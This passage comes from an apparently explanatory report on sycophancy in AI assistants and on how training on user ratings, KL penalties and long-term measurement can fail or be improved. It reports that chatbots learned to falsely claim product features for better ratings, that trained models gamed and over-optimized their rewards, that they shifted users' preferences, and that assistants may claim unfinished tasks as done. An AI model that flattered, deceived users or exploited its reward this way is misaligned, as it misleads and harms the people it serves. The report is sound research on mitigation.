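Other evidence suggests that people don't always want more sycophancy. In the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% chose the sycophantic style, well above the 33% expected by chance, but nearly half preferred a neutral or challenging assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of about 1,500 people, found no preference for greater sycophancy. Its participants had a reason to answer seriously, because the researchers picked 1% of them at random and gave each the chatbot they had asked for in one of their choices. However, the two chatbots ran on different models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, so people may have been choosing between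 them for reasons other than sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied the comparisons that developers use in training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they took replies from three public datasets of human preferences and graded how much each reply agreed with the user.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
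| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time (35.5 ÷ 60.4), a lead of about 0.36 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. In Community Alignment, they preferred it about 52% of the time, a lead of only 0.1 points.

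Agreement is often right, and the preference for it was in many cases strongest when the user's claim was valid. The collections differ most over claims that deserved correction. For mistaken moral or personal claims in Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, the figure was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who is asked, about what, and in what role. Developers can change all three, which makes this the most hopeful finding for anyone who wants to keep using people's judgments.

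Ratings from ordinary use are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at conversations with its assistant Claude that could disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or taking over their value judgments. Thumbs-ups made up a larger share of the ratings for these conversations than for conversations in general. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the result doesn't prove that they approved because of the disempowering parts. But it does show that a developer could not rely on thumbs-downs to find such conversations.

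### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

If users rate replies too early, one repair is to let them see what happens first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose doing this in simulation, since a developer can hardly let people come to harm in order to collect their opinions. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main example, it works as follows:

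1. A user who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shopping chatbot about three sets. The chatbot can see the specifications and the user can't.
2. The user picks one of the sets or decides to buy nothing.
3. Another language model, called the world model, simulates what follows, such as the buyer discovering whether the set really has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, who may be a person or another model, sees this outcome and only then judges the conversation.
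5. Training makes the replies with better hindsight judgments more likely.

A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. The argument for the method is that developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so a false promise about resolution cannot change the simulated television. The lie then earns a good rating only if it leads the user to a good purchase.

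Liang and colleagues add that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. That seems too strong, because the chatbot still influences what the user buys. If the world model wrongly rates one brand as excellent, training will reward the chatbot for steering people to that brand.

The score for how well the user did was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a person who paid $1,000 when an $800 set would have done scored 0.8. When a language model played the user and evaluator, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed this score below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the score.

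Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning the outcome of their decision.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

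A launch test based on the first row would have favored neither chatbot, even though buyers who used one of them wanted to return their purchases far more often.

Shopping suits the method unusually well because the user's requirement is clear, whether the product meets it depends on one fact, and the buyer soon finds out. Participants also made imaginary purchases based on prepared replies, which probably made it easier for them to recognize a bad outcome and blame the chatbot. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with several stages and long-delayed effects.

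The honesty the model learned about televisions carried over to other subjects to some extent. On a standard set of tests, its average score for avoiding fabrication rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings. Its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with people, changed much less, falling from 68.5% to 66.7% with hindsight training and rising to 70.0% with immediate ratings.

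### Asking real users a second time

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from people's own use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their browser extension, BITE, recognizes conversations on nine subjects, including shopping, travel and homework, and asks the user to rate the reply. It then checks for an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same subject and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it shows the user the old exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

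Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Some of the stories behind such changes would be useful to developers. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, until one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had seemed fine, but had to turn to YouTube for help and was disappointed by the meal.

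These results are very weak evidence about people in general. The 71 pairs of ratings came from only eight people, so they are not independent, and one disillusioned participant could produce much of the pattern. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and five independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result when nothing has changed. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations captured, and six of the eight participants were students or teaching assistants.

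The study also doesn't isolate the effect of experience. High first ratings tend to fall when measured again, because some were high by chance. Being asked twice may also make people more critical, and one participant said that the repeated surveys made the assistant's constant affirmation more noticeable. To separate these causes, Gebreegziabher and colleagues would need a comparison group that re-rated replies after the same delay without any related event. They present BITE as a proof of concept, and it does show that the method is feasible.

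*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered by researchers at Bocconi, Stanford and Sciences Po, is better suited to the causal question. Participants rate AI answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers vary whether people learn the correct answers before or after rating. A difference between the groups would show how much of the approval for a wrong answer comes from not knowing it is wrong.

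Delay would be a practical problem even if larger studies confirmed BITE's results. Meta trained its heart models for about 10,000 steps, and waiting 44 hours for ratings at every step would take about 50 years. A developer would instead have to collect delayed ratings and train a reward model to predict them, as feeds do with survey answers. The assistant would then learn from predicted ratings, which might be no more accurate than the feeds' 0.2 and which it could learn to exploit like any other reward.

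### Instructions in plain language

People can also say what they want before they see a reply. Feeds have long offered settings for this, but most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users touched any control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Because so few people change settings unprompted, the settings reveal little about what everyone else wants.

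Language models may make controls easier to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people steer film recommendations with requests such as "Movies with inclement weather". They add a term to the ordinary ranking formula:

score = engagement score + w × match with the request

A large model first judges how well many films fit many requests, and a smaller one learns to reproduce those judgments quickly enough to search a whole catalogue. The weight w sets how far a request can override past behaviour. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and were more satisfied, and their engagement did not fall. However, the system was trained on 220,000 simulated judgments, so it learned a language model's interpretation of what people mean.

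Assistants have an advantage over feeds in learning what users want, because their users already write to them in sentences. Some workshop participants doubted that people would write full sentences to steer a feed. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. To avoid flattery, some users told the assistant to play a critical character or phrased their prompts as firm commands. Others, particularly people coping with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation. Noshin and colleagues found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts can't show how common either group is.

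Such instructions can work. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling the model not to simply agree reduced delusion-endorsing replies by 73.8%. But a person with delusions is unlikely to write that instruction. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy notes that users mostly have to adjust an assistant's sycophancy themselves through prompts, though some companies offer a choice of personalities. As with hidden likes, most people will probably keep the default.

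A developer could also use the user's instruction as a training label, by asking an AI judge whether the reply did what the user had requested beforehand instead of asking whether the user liked it. This would favour considered wishes over momentary reactions, much as Kleinberg and colleagues favour system 2. Wishes and reactions often conflict. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI, but participants in their own study were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first.

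The AI judge may still reintroduce flattery when it interprets the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose criteria either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result is still relevant because users might ask an assistant to be supportive.

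### What delayed ratings still miss

A delayed rating can correct only the mistakes a user has since discovered. People who follow advice to leave a job learn how the next one turns out, but not what would have happened had they stayed. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' study of shoppers, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so that rating would not have penalized a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

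Luck also affects outcomes. Suppose sound advice works out 70% of the time and poor advice 50%. A developer would need about 90 rated outcomes for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could easily collect that many for a question that thousands of people ask, but couldn't for advice that depends on the details of one person's life.

An assistant's advice may harm people other than the user. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant made users less willing to repair a relationship. The user might be content with that advice a year later, but the friend they quarrelled with never gets to rate it.

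Harm that builds up over many conversations is even harder to capture. A user who has gradually stopped asking colleagues for help has no single reply to rate poorly, and by then the assistant may have helped form the standards they judge it by. A survey about the user's life would be more likely to detect the change, but the developer would not know from it which replies to train against.

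## Whether staying close to a base model limits the damage

A developer who cannot tell which replies cause harm slowly can still limit how far training moves the assistant. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the new policy moves away from a base policy, normally the model before the current round of training. Both Meta systems used such a penalty and still over-optimized. One learned to say needless goodbyes, and version 12 of the other lost engagement.

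### What the penalty allows

The penalty is based on KL divergence. For a given prompt, with π₀ as the base policy and π as the new one,

KL = sum over all replies of π(reply) × ln[π(reply) / π₀(reply)]

This is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that the base policy seldom gave. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL

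where β is the price of divergence. The best possible policy has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, call exponential tilting:

π(reply) = π₀(reply) × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

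Suppose an assistant can answer a prompt with a flattering reply or a plain one. The flattering reply has a base probability of 10%, its reward is one point higher, and β is 1. The formula multiplies 0.10 by e, which gives 0.272, and leaves the plain reply at 0.90. Dividing 0.272 by the total, 1.172, raises the flattering reply's probability to 23%.

That change raises the average reward by 0.132 and adds a divergence penalty of 0.073. If training pushed the flattering reply to 50%, the reward would rise by 0.4 but the penalty would be 0.51, a worse result than no training. The penalty therefore restrains the model, but it would be exactly the same if the favoured reply were more accurate instead of more flattering.

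### When the base moves too

A company that updates its assistant several times a year has to decide which model to stay close to. The latest release is a natural choice, since users know it and it has passed the company's tests. If each new model becomes the next base and the reward stays the same, the example continues like this:

| Round | Chance of the flattering reply | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
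|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |

No single release moves far from the one before it, yet the assistant goes from flattering one user in ten to flattering six in seven. Each round multiplies a reply's probability by e^(reward/β), so k rounds multiply it by e^(k × reward/β), the same as a single round with β divided by k. Four updates with a β of 1 therefore produce the same model as one update with a β of 0.25. This assumes that every round reaches its best policy. Real training may stop short, which slows the drift.

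Meta's character models had a moving base of this kind. Nie and colleagues penalized divergence from a reference policy that was a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The average moves in the same direction as the newest model, but more slowly. Suppose the reference shifts a tenth of the way toward the current policy at each step, measured in log-odds. The flattering reply then takes 31 steps to reach 86%, compared with four rounds in the table, and continues to rise after that.

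Earlier versions of a model can also influence later ones through the training data. Nie and colleagues started each training run from the same Llama checkpoint, but first trained the model to imitate high-scoring replies that recent models had written to users. Their KL penalty applied only during the later reinforcement learning, so it did not penalize changes the model had already picked up by imitation.

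Keeping the base model fixed avoids this accumulation, but after two years the company would be penalizing its assistant for differing from a model that knew less and refused more. Improvements would also count toward the same limit on change as flattery. The company could instead start from a newer model for its knowledge and still record how far habits such as agreeing with users have moved since the first one.

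### The over-optimization curves

The best-known measurements of what happens as a model moves away from its base come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people about every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

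They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25. By a divergence of 25, the model is no better than it was before training.

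Gao and colleagues chose the form of the first curve from data with n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

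In these experiments, runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the model much farther from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

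Aouad and colleagues have since asked how large the allowance should be. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain over the base policy cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the fraction of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, more divergence cannot help because the data cannot support it. Their advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of pM. Going from a million comparisons to a billion would then justify only about 50% more divergence.

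The experimental results fit this formula well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. The slow growth is better established than the exact formula, but nobody has yet tested it with human raters.

For flattery, however, these allowances are very large. Making a reply certain requires a divergence of −ln(its base probability), which is 2.3 for a reply that starts at 10%. An allowance of ln M, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons, is enough to turn a reply with a one-in-M chance into the only reply the model gives. A limit this loose can keep a model away from bizarre text that the reward model misjudges, but it barely constrains a habit the base model already has.

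A model may pick up a habit with little divergence from its base model. Han and colleagues' larger heart reward raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. On its own, that change requires a KL divergence of 0.017. Gao and colleagues had warned that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

Gao and colleagues' experiments also leave out the error that matters most for user feedback. They defined the gold model's scores as the truth, so their curves show only what happens when a proxy fails to predict the rater. They note that over-optimization can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, which their set-up does not capture. With such a mismatch, a reward model could predict thumbs-ups perfectly and still lead to flattery.

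This also affects the case for re-anchoring. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer divides training into k rounds and builds a new reward model from fresh ratings before each, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k, assuming that a and b stay constant and the distances add up. Fresh ratings correct the reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it. They don't help when the raters enjoy the flattery, because each new reward model learns to reward it again. Combining several reward models, another remedy that Aouad and colleagues cite, has the same limit if all of them learned from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

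### Rare replies with huge rewards

Under some conditions, a KL penalty offers no protection even against ordinary errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and considers how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). The bell curve is light-tailed, but city sizes and financial returns are often described as heavy-tailed.

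Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time but occasionally produces a reply with an extremely high score. In each row of the table below, training raises the average reward by about 1. The "heavy" column assumes that the base model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, and the "light" column assumes e^(−x).

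| Score of the rare reply | How often the trained policy gives it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

If errors in the score have a light tail, replies with extreme scores are so rare under the base model that making them more common requires moving far from it. With a heavy tail, the trained model can reach higher and higher scores while its distance from the base model shrinks toward zero. It is then no more useful than the base model, because almost all of its replies are the same as the base model's and the rest score well only through error.

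Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, usefulness keeps rising as the penalty weakens. They examined two openly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score very highly. If 1% of replies had used the best example they found, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13.

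The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent of usefulness. Light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain why Gao's curves turned downwards, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and usefulness are linked. Flattery is an obvious candidate for such a link, since it can raise a reply's rating while lowering its value.

How far the theorem applies depends on the user signal. The predicted chance of a heart lies between 0 and 1, so a reward that uses it directly cannot have a heavy tail. Messages sent, hours spent and money paid have no such upper limit, and on feeds a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the activity. An assistant rewarded in proportion to a user's total messages could gain more from one extremely active user than from helping a thousand others slightly.

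A developer can prevent that by capping the reward. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can create a new error when the true stakes are extreme. In their example, a trading program's penalty stops growing once its losses pass the cap. Similarly, if the worst possible score is a thumbs-down, an assistant can be penalized no more for encouraging a user's suicidal plans than for suggesting a dull recipe.

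### Penalizing outliers more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with chi-squared divergence, written χ²:

χ² = average, over the new policy's replies, of [π(reply) / π₀(reply) − 1]

KL takes the logarithm of the same ratio, so a reply that has become a million times more common adds only about 14 per appearance, compared with a million under chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from the first row of the table to the second cuts the KL divergence by a factor of nearly 50 but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100 to about 10,000, so chi-squared penalizes the more extreme trick more heavily.

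The proposal comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward across the base policy's behaviour, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √[(1 − r²) × χ²])

If the right-hand side is above zero, the trained model must be better than the base model. Developers can calculate everything on that side except r.

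That exception is serious, and the guarantee's condition is hard to meet when r is small. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so the right-hand side is positive only if the proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum. This threshold is 44% of the maximum for a correlation of 0.9, 87% for 0.5, and 98% for 0.2. One platform reported 0.2 as the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers. The correlation between thumbs-ups and users' real interests is unknown. A developer could estimate it from delayed ratings, but then the guarantee would cover only what delayed ratings measure.

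Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. This is strong evidence for using some penalty when the reward model is at fault, but weak evidence for switching from KL to chi-squared, because the gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation among the KL runs (0.27).

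The choice of what to compare made a bigger difference in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. A penalty on changes to individual doses did not improve on the base policy, because the effects of slightly smaller doses added up and pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. When the penalty covered glucose levels as well as doses, the harm measured by the true reward fell by about a third. The two penalties are the same for single replies to fixed prompts, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train models over whole conversations or with tools.

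*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework, which uses a single correlation to describe how good the proxy is. That may not be enough for an assistant with many kinds of users. Thumbs-up ratings could correlate strongly with usefulness for 98% of users and negatively for the other 2%, and the overall correlation would still be high.

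### A few users inside an average

The same difficulty affects the limit on divergence from the base model. In the version that Aouad and colleagues study, the limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a policy that matches the base model on most prompts can far exceed the limit on a few.

Suppose 2% of prompts come from people who will reward a harmful, validating reply. The base model gives that reply 1% of the time, and it earns 3 points more than the alternatives. For everyone else, no reply has an advantage, so training changes nothing. Three rules that sound alike have very different results:

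| Rule | Chance of the harmful reply for the 2% | Average KL over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| KL of at most 0.05 on every prompt | 5.5% | 0.001 |
| Penalty on every prompt, β = 1 | 17% | 0.007 |
| KL of at most 0.05 on average | 68% | 0.05 |

Under a fixed penalty on divergence from the base model, how much the replies to one prompt change doesn't depend on the other prompts. Under a cap on average divergence, small changes for most users leave room for larger changes for the vulnerable ones. Some developers come close to using an average cap without intending to. According to Kwa and colleagues, developers often adjust β, the weight of the penalty, during training to keep the divergence near a target. If changing the replies to most prompts would do little more to raise the reward, β falls, and replies to the remaining prompts can change more.

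In simulation, Williams and colleagues produced a model that harmed only such a minority, and a developer who watched only the average divergence could easily miss the harm. Even under the penalty in the table, the average divergence is 0.007, less than half of what was needed for the goodbyes.

Capping divergence on every prompt protects the minority best, but it also blocks large improvements. If the base model gives dangerous advice on one medical question, the developer wants that reply to change completely. The cap is also hard to enforce, because training usually samples too few replies to each prompt to measure the divergence accurately. As a workable compromise, developers could report the highest divergences as well as the average, and have someone read the conversations where the model has moved furthest.

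### What a feed would stay close to

Recommender systems have no obvious equivalent of the base model. The usual candidate is a chronological feed, because no one has tuned it to users' reactions. Strictly speaking, it doesn't work as a base policy because it gives one order of posts a probability of 1 and every other order 0. Any policy that sometimes shows a different order therefore has an infinite KL divergence from it.

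A slightly random version solves this. Let the base policy choose the next post with a probability proportional to e^(−age/τ), so that newer posts are likelier and τ sets how quickly the odds fall. If S is the post's engagement score, the tilting formula gives

probability proportional to e^(S/β − age/τ)

which favours posts with the highest value of S − (β/τ) × age. Staying close to a chronological feed therefore amounts to taking points off a post as it gets older. If β/τ is 0.05 per hour, the school question that scored 0.60 in the earlier example beats the joke that scored 0.52 unless it is at least 1.6 hours older. An engineer could add that term without any theory of divergence.

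A chronological feed is not harmless either. When Facebook and Instagram tried one in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose. Such a feed also favours accounts that post often, and creators would soon learn to post more often.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposes comparing users' preferences instead of posts. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system itself causes. A recommender that plans ahead can earn more reward by making its users' tastes easier to satisfy. To counter this, the paper trains a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. It also defines a set of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without the system's interference, and the recommender loses reward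 for causing shifts outside that set. In simulations, this avoided manipulation while still producing engagement.

Penalizing shifts in users' preferences is attractive for an assistant because KL divergence measures changes in wording, and two changes of equal size can matter very differently to the reader. A penalty on preference shift would ignore more frequent exclamation marks but would respond to a slight change in tone that gradually made people less willing to hear disagreement.

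It also needs much more information. Past data come from people already using a tuned system, so they contain little evidence of how tastes develop without one. Someone also has to decide which changes are safe. A student who learns to like difficult books has undergone a preference shift, possibly because the assistant worked as intended. Williams and colleagues cite the proposal as one of several attempts to remove the incentive to influence users, and say it is unclear whether any of them is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

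### If the base model already flatters

Staying close to the base policy may not be safe where sycophancy is concerned, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is. The safety-trained Llama model that Williams and colleagues started from was already markedly sycophantic on political questions, and training on simulated user feedback made it worse. They say it is "somewhat unclear" how much of language models' sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was present in the text the models first learned from.

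If the base model is already sycophantic, training can leave it with more flattery. If the flattering reply starts at 50% instead of 10%, one round with the same reward takes it to 73%. The penalty for moving away from the base also makes flattery harder to remove, and the closer a developer keeps the model to the base, the more flattery remains. To bring flattery down from 50% to 10% with a β of 1, the plain reply's reward must be 2.2 points higher than the flattering reply's, a lead at which raters would choose the plain reply nine times out of ten.

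Choosing an earlier model solves only part of the problem. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, it restored a version that Altman also considered too sycophantic. A developer could go back to the model before any reinforcement learning, but that model has learned from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. It also lacks much of the training that makes an assistant useful and safe.

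The objection is therefore right about what a KL penalty cannot do, but a penalty can still limit how much flattery a new reward adds, whatever the starting level. The best base for this is a model with the same knowledge, helpfulness training and safety training but no training on user signals, like the twin proposed for long-term holdouts. Divergence from the twin would mostly reflect what the thumbs-ups and hearts had changed. The twin would still have any tendency to agree that it had learned from paid raters. The developer would therefore also need to test how often the assistant endorses claims it should correct, and set a limit on that rate that does not depend on the base model's rate.

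## How conversation and delegated action change the problem

A feed and an assistant can learn from the same signals, such as likes and return visits, but the assistant has more ways to get them. It can change the user's mind through conversation, or claim to have finished a task it never did.

| | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Posts that other people have written | Replies it composes for one person |
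| When the user objects | Shows something else | Can argue back |
| Knowledge of the user | Mostly clicks, follows and viewing time | Whatever the user has told it, often in detail |
| Unseen actions | Leaves posts out | Runs searches, edits files, makes bookings |

Most of these are differences of degree. X's ranker chose from about 1,500 candidate posts, and if the appeal of posts follows a bell curve, the most appealing of 1,500 is about 3.3 standard deviations above the average. A feed can also hide one side of an argument. But its posts weren't written specifically for the user, and a post can't reply when the user disagrees with it.

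### When advice changes the standards people judge it by

Methods for training language models generally treat a user's preferences as fixed, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change considerably over months of use. Some of that change would happen without the system, and "preference shift" refers only to the part that the system causes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the idea a precise form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation and a single fixed function scores the result. Their version adds the user's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the score becomes

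reward = R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

An action can now change θ as well as the situation, so the user may score the same action differently before and after the change. Under this definition, a system influences a user if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

Suppose a man who wants to see more of his friends asks an assistant to plan two weekends. It could suggest evenings out, which he would rate 4 out of 5 both times. Or it could argue that his friends wear him out and suggest staying in. That advice deserves a 2 by his original standards, but by the second weekend the conversation has changed his mind, and he rates it 5.

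| Whose standards count | Evenings out | Staying in |
|---|---|---|
| His original ones, for both weekends | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| His standards at the time of each weekend | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| His standards at the end | 4 + 4 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

A later survey can capture only the man's current preferences, so it records the 5, and the company concludes that staying in was the better advice. Waiting another six months changes nothing unless his old wishes return. Hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing how things turned out, would help if the assistant had lied to him about his friends, but not if he knows the facts and sincerely likes the result.

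Carroll and colleagues argue that feeds trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the middle row, because each click reflects what a person wants at that moment. The usual way of training assistants on ratings is closer to the bottom row, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. In the example, the feed's way of counting still favours going out. But each further weekend adds 5 points for staying in and 4 for going out, so the totals are equal after three weekends and staying in is ahead from the fourth.

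The paper proves this more generally for a simplified case in which one action permanently switches the user from one set of preferences to another. If the new preferences lead to higher average ratings than the old ones ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will gain by making the switch.

This complicates the case for long-term measurement. Measuring over a longer period removes the reward for clickbait, because clickbait eventually makes users trust the feed less. But it can also create a reward for changing people in ways that take time to produce results. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

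A company could instead record what people want beforehand and make the assistant follow those preferences, as in the top row. This protects the man with the friends but fails someone who starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought and would have come to question them. An assistant that kept following that person's initial preferences would encourage the patterns. The paper calls this "reward lock-in."

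We also can't tell from the numbers whether a change from a 2 to a 5 was manipulation or growth. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose standards count and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful rule allows only behaviour that every version of the user would prefer to having no assistant at all, and in some of their examples the only behaviour that passes is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so.

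### Selection can reward influence that training ignores

A developer might train only on the next reply so that the assistant gains nothing from changing a user's future wishes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how that protection can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later encounters. For example, a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable. A short-sighted learner does not respond to the second incentive, which exists but stays hidden.

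The researchers tested this with a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately, while cooperating gains a full point on the next turn. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These learners often came to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward, because selection favoured those that happened to act in ways that raised their later rewards.

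In a toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, the same kind of selection improved accuracy faster and also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. The simulation assumes that seeing an article raises interest in its topic, so it can't show how suggestible real readers are. But it does show that how a company chooses among systems can matter as much as the reward each system is trained on.

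Launch tests that favour versions with high retention are a similar outer round of selection. The pressure is much weaker than in the experiments, because a company compares only a handful of candidates a few times a year. Larger populations and more frequent selection made the hidden incentive easier to find in the experiments.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment so that any later benefit from one learner's actions goes to the next learner. It worked well in the small game and poorly in the news simulation. For an assistant, it would mean rotating candidate versions among users during a launch test, so that no version benefits from the changes it made in people. Rotation would also hide the slow effects that long-term holdouts are designed to detect, so a company would need to rotate versions when choosing a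 release and keep groups fixed when looking for harm.

### How far chatbots change people's minds

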